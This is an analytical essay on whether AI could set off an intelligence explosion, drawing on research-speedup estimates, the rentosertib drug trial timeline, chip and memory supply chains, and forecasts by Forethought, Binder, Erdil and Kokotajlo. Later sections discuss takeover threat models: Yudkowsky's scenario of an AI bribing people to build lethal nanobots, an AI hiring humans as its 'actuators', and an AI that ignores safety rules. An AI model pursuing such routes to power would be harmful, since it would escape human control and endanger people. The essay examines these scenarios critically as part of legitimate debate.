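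Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said these weaknesses did not surprise him.

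Part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about what good research taste is. Anthropic built a separate benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and estimated that human researchers agreed with the benchmark's preferred answer 77% of the time. An AI trained on such preferences can learn what researchers like but can't easily learn which of two popular ideas would have worked.

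### From automated tasks to an explosion

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating individual tasks does not automate the whole process, let alone cause an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's description of research includes five steps: designing an improvement, writing tests to judge it, building the software to try it at scale, catching errors during training, and fitting the result into the main model. If an agent succeeded at each step 46% of the time without help, and success at one step did not affect the odds at another, it would complete all five only about 2% of the time.

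If a computer can check the result of each step, though, the agent can retry the steps that fail. With three independent attempts at each step, its chance of completing all five rises to about 42%. The improvement would be smaller if the agent kept failing for the same reason, and without a reliable check it might stop after a failed attempt or keep retrying after a successful one.

Narayanan is right that automating tasks is different from automating research, but research can become much faster long before it is fully automated, because people can also do the checking. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Even so, Anthropic's progress had probably doubled.

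Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, also distinguishes fast research from an explosion, and this distinction is harder to dismiss. He calls the improvement "lossy" because friction uses up some of each gain before it can contribute to the next. A lossy loop can still double the pace of progress, but it may not keep doubling it, and METR's data cover only about a year of faster progress.

If Anthropic's pace doubled once and then stays constant, the year to October 2027 would again bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles every year, it would bring four. The two possibilities look much the same so far, but only the second would lead towards an explosion. Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but she makes clear that this applies only if the acceleration compounds. The technical workers METR surveyed expected slower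 growth in AI's usefulness to them. Looking back, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027, though people are poor at predicting such things.

The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio questions the interests behind the figures. Anthropic was selling shares to the public when METR's assessment came out, and investors may pay more for a company whose product helps to improve itself. That incentive doesn't explain why Anthropic's public estimate in August sounded lower than its private one, but a company that wants to avoid regulation, or to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy, has a reason to report less acceleration. Google and OpenAI have similar mixed motives. The best remedy would be for companies to let outsiders publish the evidence as well as the conclusion.

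Patel replies to the sceptics that AI research, like mathematics, has checkable measures of success. Researchers can test whether a new training method lowers a model's error at predicting text, or whether a change makes a program run faster. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and learns from those that pass a check. This method has already produced rapid gains in mathematics and coding, so it could do the same for much of AI research.

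The comparison is good but incomplete, because testing a training method can take thousands of chips, and a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. A clear measure doesn't guarantee success either. The code that runs finished models is fairly easy to test for speed and correctness, but work on it had one of the lowest success rates in OpenAI's figures. In Yi and Gosai's tests of AI research, models did worst on pre-training, even though researchers have an unusually clear target there, the error at predicting text.

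Patel's argument explains how AI could improve very quickly at AI research without becoming equally good at everything else. A model that writes better code and runs better experiments could help train a successor that is better still at both. This loop could repeat many times, using only results that a computer can check, without making the models any better at judging a philosophical argument, running an organisation or deciding which research is worth doing.

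Such narrow progress might eventually spread, because an AI far better than people at inventing learning methods might invent one that taught judgement from a handful of examples. Its other abilities could then catch up quickly. But the need for human judgement could stop the self-improvement loop before that happens. If people still had to decide what to work on, and this took a tenth of the time they used to spend on research, AI could speed up their research at most tenfold, even if it did everything else instantly. Cotra infers a speedup of about that size for Anthropic, so if her estimate is right, further gains may soon require AI to help with those decisions too.

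## An AI-discovered drug and the time that experiments take

AI companies can test most ideas about AI on their own computers. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to get better or worse, and a more intelligent biologist would have to wait just as long. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, made this objection in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. He told readers not to worry in their lifetimes about the singularity, the point at which self-improving AI would make progress too fast for people to imagine what comes next.

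Kelly accepts that people will probably build an AI more intelligent than themselves, perhaps well before 2045. He imagines such an AI appearing on the web on 12 February 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day. Those who expect more make a mistake he calls thinkism, the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Nobody can find out how cells age by reading everything published on the subject, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times as intelligent as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run very fast, but researchers have to check the simulation against real cells, which still change at their normal speed.

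This is titotal's point about the falling apple, applied to laboratories. Kelly is right that thought can't replace missing data, but he underestimates how much was left to discover in the data people already had. The scenario he mocks begins with an AI that works out within hours how proteins fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict the shapes of proteins, which won its creators a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold needed experiments too, but laboratories had already done most of them, over decades of measuring the protein structures it learned from.

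### From a target to a Phase 3 trial

New drugs are a harder case, because nobody can look up how a new molecule will affect patients. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose what its drug rentosertib should act on and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, and existing drugs only slow the decline.

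*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI worked. One program ranked possible targets by combining measurements of patients' lung tissue with maps of how proteins interact and the text of papers, trial records and grant applications. The researchers had checked this method by training it on data from before a certain date and seeing whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up later. The top-ranked target for lung scarring was TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a target for this disease. A second program then ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules that would block TNIK.

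Chemists still had to make the molecules and test them. The first ones that blocked TNIK effectively didn't dissolve well, and liver tissue broke them down too quickly, so the team went through further rounds of design. The team had a molecule ready for formal safety studies about 18 months after finding the target.

Trials in people come in phases. Phase 1 usually tests safety in healthy volunteers, Phase 2 looks for side effects and early signs of benefit in patients, and Phase 3 tests on more patients whether the drug works. In *Clinical Research News*, Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, dates the choice of target to the end of 2019 and gives the company's plan up to approval. The dates of the Phase 2a trial come from *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the company's researchers. Together they give this timetable, in which everything after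 September 2026 is still a plan:

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the molecule | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 months |
| Safety studies and trials in healthy people | Mid-2021 to June 2023 | 24 months |
| Phase 2a trial | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 months |
| Interval before Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months |
| Enrolling Phase 3 patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 months |
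| Treating the last patients and analysing the results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 months |
| Application and official review | December 2029 to September 2030 | 9 months |

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose in its Phase 3 trial, which it called the first for a drug from generative AI. If the company keeps to its plan, approval will come four years later, nearly eleven years after the target was chosen.

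### What 71 patients could show

The Phase 2a trial, whose results *Nature Medicine* published in June 2025, took place at 22 sites in China. Its 71 patients received either a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after breathing in fully.

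According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025), the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 ml, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.9 to 185.9. The 17 on placebo lost 20.3 ml, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6. The average gain on the highest dose is above the smallest change that makes a difference to patients, which the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts at about 80 ml.

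With so few patients, however, chance could explain the result. The two groups differ by about 119 ml, but combining their intervals gives a rough range of −11 to 249 ml for the true difference, so the drug may have had no benefit. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, whatever their cause, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from the lead investigator's hospital in Beijing, reports better quality-of-life scores at the highest dose, but the trial's authors called these data "largely inconclusive".

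These 35 people are too few to give a firm answer, however intelligent the analyst, so the Phase 3 trial will enrol 320 patients at about 50 sites. They will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, because a benefit that appears after 12 weeks may not last.

Sceptics can also point to drugs that looked promising until patients took them. In August, HCPLive (2026) reported on a trial of pamufetinib, another drug for lung scarring. About 10% of patients on the drug suffered worsening or new lung disease, compared with 4% of the control group. Patients' lung capacity also changed unfavourably, which the investigators attributed partly to the drug acting on proteins other than its intended targets. To reduce this risk, Ren and colleagues had tested rentosertib in the laboratory against hundreds of related enzymes, but such tests cover only the side effects that researchers think to look for.

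Even a new way of taking the same drug means starting clinical trials again. OINDPnews' *Insilico Medicine gets clearance for Phase 1 trial of rentosertib* (2026) reports that Insilico is developing an inhaled version, which may work faster and at lower doses. In rats, the inhaled drug was about 50 times as concentrated in the lungs as in the blood. The company still has to begin with Phase 1, because healthy people's lungs might react badly to the spray.

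### Where the eleven years go

Drug companies usually need two and a half to four years to get from the start of a project to a molecule worth developing. On that basis, AI saved Insilico between 12 and 30 months, which shortened the planned time to approval by 9% to 19%. These figures are the company's own comparisons with an industry average, so they are only a rough guide. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the early work but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

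Computer engineers know the underlying arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that making one part of a computation faster helps little if the rest takes most of the time. For a research programme, the law gives

*new total = time experiments take + time thinking takes / speedup of thinking*

Suppose a drug programme takes 12 years, four of thinking and eight of experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the programme still takes 8.4 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would only reduce it to eight. Halving the time that experiments take would also reduce it to eight, even if the thinking got no faster.

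Rentosertib is another example of this effect. If AI had found the target and designed the molecule instantly, the planned approval date would be March 2029 instead of September 2030.

But Kelly's explanation, the slow pace of living things, accounts for little of the remaining time. Patients took the drug for 12 weeks in Phase 2a and will take it for 52 weeks in Phase 3. That is about 15 months out of nearly eleven years, and the animal studies and short Phase 1 trials would not add much. The official review is planned to take six months. Enrolling patients for Phase 3 will take 26 months, and another 25 months passed between the last Phase 2a patient and the first Phase 3 patient. That interval was long even though Insilico went straight to Phase 3 in China without a Phase 2b trial, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports.

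Most of the delay therefore comes from finding patients, planning trials and obtaining money and permission. People could do all of this faster if they wanted to badly enough. For a sceptic, this is a weaker limit than a cell's metabolism, though an AI could not remove it by thinking either. It would have to persuade hospitals, investors and regulators to change how they work.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

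Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays as slow as before. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, disputes this assumption in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what AI could do for the world. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He suggests asking in the same way how much a task benefits from more intelligence, and what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

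He largely agrees with Kelly. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and the limits he lists include data, the speed of the outside world and people's willingness to change. But he thinks it is a mistake to see AI as a tool for analysing whatever data biologists give it. He imagines millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. These copies would decide which experiments to run and direct robots or people to run them. Slow experiments would hold the copies back at first, but over time the copies would find ways around them.

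One way is to choose experiments better. Insilico Medicine (2026) stated in July that it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules in each programme, so its chemists waste less time on molecules that don't work. Another is to run more experiments at once. Amdahl's law limits how soon one programme can finish, but not how many can run side by side. If AI designed ten times as many good drugs, the first would still take 8.4 years in the example above, but ten times as many would then arrive every year. Hospitals would have to run more trials, however. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial needs about 50 sites to enrol some 12 patients a month, so ten such trials would need about 500 sites.

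More effective drugs would also need smaller trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and a small benefit takes many patients to distinguish from chance. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so if a drug helped twice as much as the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib was designed to detect, 80 patients could show it instead of 320. Enrolling them at the same rate would take under seven months instead of 26. Safety would be harder to establish with so few patients. If 40 of the 80 took the drug, a side effect that occurs in one person in a hundred would probably not appear.

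Amodei's example of a fast trial is that of the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved after nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. But vaccines in a pandemic were unusually easy to test. Governments paid in advance, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and so many people caught the virus that researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers within a few months. Lung scarring, by contrast, progresses over years and affects far fewer people.

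For slow diseases, his most promising suggestion is better measurement. If an early change in the blood reliably predicted how a patient would be a year later, a trial could stop after a few weeks. The Phase 2a trial looked for such signals. *AI Meets IPF* reports that levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making scar tissue, fell most in patients whose lung capacity improved. If a 12-week blood test could replace the 52-week measurement, Phase 3 would end nine months sooner. But researchers have to follow patients for the full year to find out whether the early signal predicts the later outcome, so a new measurement saves time only on later drugs. They may also have to repeat the year-long study for drugs that work differently.

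Amodei expects new instruments and methods to matter most. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that AI could make them at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few researchers make many of these discoveries and that people could have made some of them much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. In that case, they lacked the idea. Once they had it, the old delays still applied, and regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in 2023, eleven years after researchers had turned CRISPR into an editing tool.

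Amodei concludes that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. He doubts that it could fit a century's progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. Even the slower forecast would require progress to be about ten times as fast. For the 12-year programme to speed up that much, its eight years of experiments would have to shrink to about ten months, less time than rentosertib's patients will spend taking the drug in Phase 3. Tenfold progress would therefore have to come mainly from running many more programmes at once and from drugs that work so well that short trials can show it.

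The forecast also depends on institutions that move slowly. Amodei hopes that AI will help improve the clinical trial system, but his later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

### Evidence from trials and automated laboratories

If Amodei is right, AI should eventually choose drugs that succeed more often in patients. There was little sign of this by mid-2025. Zhavoronkov and his colleagues acknowledged in the Phase 2a paper that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs, and that none had yet passed Phase 3. By July 2026, Insilico had proposed 31 molecules for development, of which 13 had permission for trials in people and one had reached Phase 3. Most of the molecules are too recent to have succeeded or failed, so these figures measure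 how quickly the company produces candidates, not how good they are.

The success rate matters more than the speed of design. If one candidate in ten reaches the market, each new drug requires trials of ten candidates on average. Raising the rate to one in five would yield twice as many drugs from the same hospitals and patients, without making any trial faster. AI might manage this by learning from trial results, but each result would take years.

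Automated laboratories help with an earlier part of the process. Insilico used an AI-run laboratory to study how blocking TNIK affects ageing cells, and found fewer signs of ageing. The company says this doesn't establish rentosertib as an anti-ageing drug. Robots can work through the night and handle thousands of samples at once, which saves much human labour, but they can't speed up the biological processes in the samples.

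The experiments by Ren and colleagues show how long each step can take. To test whether rentosertib stops lung cells from turning into the type that produces scars, the researchers grew the cells for several days, added the drug, and examined them on the eighth day. Their main test in mice took three weeks, and a test of the inhaled version in rats took four. A robot could run the cell test on a thousand molecules in the same eight days. But if each round of design depended on the results of the previous one, ten rounds would take 80 days, however quickly the AI planned them. That is still far faster than most laboratories work today, so automation could speed up early research considerably before reaching this limit.

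### Research that needs no patients

Kelly's objection mostly doesn't apply to mathematics, because a computer can check a proof as soon as someone has written it in a suitable form. It also doesn't apply to much of software, since a programmer can usually run a new program within minutes. These are also the fields where AI has advanced fastest. AI research is somewhere between these fields and biology. Its experiments need scarce computing power and some training runs last for months, but they don't depend on the speed of biological processes such as cell division.

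An intelligence explosion could therefore be over before the first drug it inspired had reached patients. If AI went from roughly human-level to far superhuman during 2027, Insilico would still be enrolling patients for a trial that began in 2026. Kelly gives good reasons to doubt that such an AI would cure ageing within days, but they don't rule out such an AI or show that it would be no cause for worry.

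Medicine is also slow partly out of respect for patients. Amodei counts laws and the duty not to harm people among the limits on what AI can do, but only for an AI that shares those values. An AI that didn't share them would have no reason to wait for volunteers, placebo groups or a six-month review, and it wouldn't have to show that a substance meant to harm people was safe. It would still need laboratories to make the substance and experiments to find out whether it worked.

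## The chips, power and machines an AI would need

An AI needs chips and electricity to keep running, and far more of both to grow. People mine the materials, build the factories and operate the power stations, so if they stopped work, the AI would soon stop too. Sceptics conclude that an AI's growth will have to wait for factories that take years to build, and that an AI that depends on people is badly placed to take control from them.

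### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia, the best-known seller of AI chips, designs them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC builds up the circuits in layers on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and it sold just 44 of them in 2024.

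The chip also needs fast memory beside it, because it has to repeatedly fetch the billions of numbers that make up an AI model. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. TSMC or a contractor then packages the processor and several stacks on one base. Manufacturers put the finished chips into servers, often eight to a server, and a data centre supplies power and cooling.

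How long all this takes depends on whether existing factories can meet the order. These are rough figures for the mid-2020s:

| Stage | With existing capacity | To add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Design | No wait for an existing design | Two to three years and several hundred million dollars for a new one |
| Lithography | Included in fabrication | A year or more, and about $200 million, for each EUV machine |
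| Fabrication | Three to four months | Two to four years, and $20 billion or more, for a factory |
| Memory | About six months | Two to three years, and $10 billion or more, for a factory |
| Packaging | A few weeks | One to two years, and billions of dollars, for a plant |
| Data centre | Weeks to install the servers | One to three years, including the power supply |

Existing chips can therefore arrive within a year of being ordered, but an order for more than the factories can make takes several years. For the last stage, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by the researcher Damon Binder, puts the cost of an eight-chip server at about $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling and networking. Each server draws about 12 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt data centre, which would use the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run about 80,000 servers and would cost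 about $35 billion.

A buyer in a hurry can shorten some delays. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in an empty factory in Memphis in 122 days, and brought in gas turbines to help power them. That time doesn't include making the chips, which TSMC had already done.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Demand for memory chips has grown faster than factories can supply them. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, explains that AI companies' demand for high-bandwidth memory has caused shortages in other industries. The president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary said in November that customers were getting about half the DRAM (the standard type of working memory) they asked for. Micron won't start moving equipment into a new factory in Hiroshima until the second half of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further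 in 2027-2028*.

Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, reports that both companies expect the memory chip shortage to last for years, even though they are investing more, because the manufacturing process has become so complex. AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and cars for memory, but if AI already used half of the total, taking the other half would only double its supply. Any further growth would require new factories.

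The shortage may be less severe than it looks, since customers who expect to receive half of what they order have a reason to order too much. Manufacturers also have a reason to expand cautiously. In July, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described investors' fears that the boom would end in oversupply. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*), which shift some of that risk to the buyers. An AI company that promised to buy memory for a decade could probably persuade manufacturers to build more factories, but it would still have to wait for them to be finished.

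AI companies could still use the chips they already have. If better software alone could make AI far more capable than humans, the intelligence explosion might happen before Micron had equipped its factory.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways in which AI could help produce better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same factories produce better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more factories, along with the mines and transport that supply them.

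For each loop, Forethought estimates the delay, the chance that the loop would keep accelerating by itself once AI had taken over the work, and how far it could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits. Effective compute counts better software as if it were more computing power.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | 50% | A trillionfold |
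| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, or 10¹⁴-fold using all the Sun's energy |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out laws, wars and other human obstacles. The later loops are slower because they involve more physical work. They are also harder to automate, since specialists outside AI companies pass much of the knowledge to one another, and new hardware has to be tested in the real world.

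On the other hand, the later loops are less likely to fade. Software research may give less than one doubling for each doubling of effort, but twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, as long as materials last. If the robots also improve robot design, output more than doubles. However, if only Earth's energy is available, Forethought expects much larger total gains from software than from building more chips, though its software estimate is especially uncertain.

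The strength of the supply-chain objection depends on how far the software loop gets by itself. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and further progress waits for chips and factories. Forethought estimates that a thousandfold improvement is roughly equal to one jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In another scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to build factories before the delays in the table can slow progress.

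The loops also differ in who controls them. A single company with enough chips could run the software loop, but the chip technology loop would involve firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and the production loop would involve much of the world's heavy industry. More people would therefore have a say in a slower explosion.

### Robots that build robots

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks how fast industry could grow if AI could do all human thinking work at a competitive cost but there were no other new technology. Such an AI could also control robots. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night, doing a job that pays $30 an hour, would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

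At present, a country that built twice as many factories couldn't find twice as many people to work in them. If factories could make their own workers, the limit would be how quickly industry could copy itself. Binder estimated this from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, together with data on the equipment each industry owns. With factories running about as hard as they could in a national emergency, the highest sustainable growth rate is 0.788 a year. The formula

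*doubling time = 0.693 / growth rate*

then gives ten and a half months. Construction delays make each doubling longer, but Binder still puts it well under two years. If people consumed half of what the economy produced and reinvested the rest, output would double every 20 months.

These speeds apply to an economy already organised around making machines. Today's economy mostly produces consumer goods and services and has few robots, so Binder expects its first doubling to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

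Binder's method may miss the hardest step. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought the main bottleneck could be doubling production of the most advanced chips every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, so industry could make up for long delays by spending more on them, but conceded that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector. This matters because the tables count in dollars, and while an extra billion dollars soon buys a lot more concrete, it doesn't buy five more EUV machines if the only company that makes their mirrors is already at full capacity.

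Binder has a better answer to the objection that robots won't be able to do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works for tasks people can learn quickly, but less well for those that need years of training.

The person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the EA Forum commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, since Binder assumes we already have the kind of AI that sceptics doubt will arrive soon. But Binder's calculation does refute the claim that factories could never grow much faster than they do now.

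### Growing everything at once

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, expect very fast growth but reject the usual story of how it would begin. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that talking about an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. On this view, AI will transform the economy by doing most kinds of work, of which research is only one.

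Inventions also depend on the economy around them. Erdil gives the example of the light bulb. Thomas Edison had to test many filaments to find one that lasted, and then build power stations and lines, because homes had no electricity. Besiroglu adds that nobody in 2005 had a design for the solar panels of 2025. Manufacturers found the improvements by making and selling panels.

Patel suggested that a superintelligence could avoid the rest of the economy by building a city of robot factories in the desert, like another Shenzhen. Erdil found this much more plausible than an explosion from software alone, but pointed out that the chip industry uses materials from all over the world and would be very hard even to double. Erdil thought the smallest self-sufficient economy would be larger than one city but could be much smaller than the world.

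Erdil and Matthew Barnett quantify part of this argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about half of that growth to additional machines and buildings, and only about 0.4 percentage points to research and development. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude from growth theory that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even by itself, whereas automating research would speed up that increase but might not be enough to cause it.

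The historical figures are weak evidence about AI, though. They come from an economy in which the number of researchers grew slowly, so they can't show what would happen if it grew a thousandfold. They also measure economic value, and an AI could gain a military or political advantage from research that added almost nothing to national income.

Erdil and Barnett's stronger argument is about how well more thinking can replace experiments. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the same value held in AI research, and thinking and experiments started out equally important, even unlimited thinking would make research only about five times as fast without more chips for experiments. But nobody knows whether AI research resembles manufacturing in this respect, since Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI companies point in opposite directions.

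### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

Erdil now works at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

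Erdil and Kokotajlo both traced their disagreement to the software loop. Erdil doubts that AI could keep improving by many powers of ten with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data from the real world. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, and he expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly.

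Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he thinks it as likely to come after that year as before it. In 2025 he expected AI to be able to do every remote job in about 2045. The two forecasts cover different things, but he has clearly become more impressed by AI. In the earlier interview, Besiroglu said an AI that could finish any new video game would change his mind substantially. Erdil now expects AI to beat any game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027, and robots to fold laundry at about human speed.

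The two agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that society needs a plan either way. A government that took a one-in-five chance of this seriously would do much the same as one that thought it more likely than not. So the most prominent defender of the bottleneck argument no longer offers much reassurance about the next few years.

### Factories made of molecules

Some proponents think an AI could avoid the whole supply chain with molecular nanotechnology. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed assemblers, machines small enough to build objects by moving individual molecules into place. Assemblers that could copy themselves would multiply like bacteria, and a few could soon become enough to make almost anything.

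The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that such machines could never work. Their fingers would be made of atoms, so not enough fingers would fit around a reaction (the "fat fingers" problem), and the atom they were moving would stick to them (the "sticky fingers" problem). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that the enzymes and ribosomes in living cells already assemble molecules without them. In their published exchange of 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon crystals. Living cells show that some molecular machines are possible, but not that machines could build with the hard, dry materials in Drexler's designs.

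Yudkowsky took up the idea in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In his scenario, a superintelligence emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins. These form a simple factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that spread through the air, enter people's blood and kill everyone at once. The AI would have to get the design right almost entirely by calculation, since it has no laboratory of its own.

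titotal investigated how far research on such machines had got in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). One group had simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In the simulation, the pair tended to come away again with the tool, much as Smalley had warned. The best version failed four times out of five, although a later and more detailed simulation had it succeed every time. The physicist Philip Moriarty then tried to work with real diamond. After ten months the team had only a few blurred images of the surface, and it switched to silicon. The group had hoped to sell working nanofactories by 2030, and Yudkowsky himself had guessed in 1999 that the technology would arrive by 2010.

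titotal concludes that experiments would hold back a superintelligence too. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for anything this large, so researchers use approximations and have to check them. If an AI relied on people in a laboratory, it would have to work at their pace. If it wanted an automated laboratory instead, people would have to build one first, which would probably take years.

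A commenter under the post argued that the slow progress of a few underfunded scientists is weak evidence of what a million superintelligences could do. The commenter guessed that the superintelligences would have a 50% chance of building some kind of powerful nanofactory, but only a 5% chance of building one from diamond-like materials. titotal also thinks it very likely that something more impressive than bacteria is physically possible, so the two disagree mostly about how many experiments it would take to build it.

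Neither side can settle that yet, but titotal has the stronger argument about speed. AlphaFold could learn from decades of laboratory measurements, but there are no such measurements for machines that nobody has built. Moriarty's main difficulties were restoring a worn tip and preparing a clean surface, problems that are hard to foresee in a simulation. A plan that needs a new kind of machine to work at the first attempt is unlikely to succeed, even for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's later writing relies much less on nanotechnology.

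### Paying people to do the work

Proponents reply more simply that an AI wouldn't have to run an industry to use it. Nobody runs the whole chip industry today. Nvidia owns no chip factories, TSMC can't make an EUV machine, and ASML buys its mirrors from a German company. They all buy what they need, and an AI with money could do the same, either directly or through the company that owned it. Binder uses a middling estimate that a single eight-chip server could eventually do the work of more than a hundred people, so an AI would have plenty of work to sell.

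The commenter who disagreed with titotal says people would serve as the AI's "actuators", the parts of a machine that move. Davidson and MacAskill similarly suggest, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, that an industrial explosion would begin with people working under AI direction, before robots could build more robots without human help. Better direction might raise output considerably even in existing factories.

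titotal answers that some of the workers would tell others what the AI was planning. That is a good objection to a secret plan to build weapons, but most of what an AI needs is ordinary. People already build data centres, memory factories and robots as fast as they can because it pays well, and they would have no reason to refuse an AI's orders for more. Whether an AI could also persuade people to do things against their own interests is a separate matter.

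An AI in a data centre wouldn't be helpless if it could hire people, but it would still face delays. Memory buyers in 2026 had money and willing suppliers, yet many received only half of what they had ordered. An AI that relied on people would need their cooperation for years, and in that time a handful of companies, or the governments that regulate them, could cut off its supply of new chips. To do so, they would have to recognise the danger and agree to give up a valuable customer before robots could replace their workers.

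## Whether greater intelligence gives power over people and institutions

An AI that depended on chip makers, power companies and governments would need their cooperation. It might win them over by argument, or become so useful that they let it make decisions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that greater intelligence would bring much power by either route. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI will change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control.

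### Capability and power

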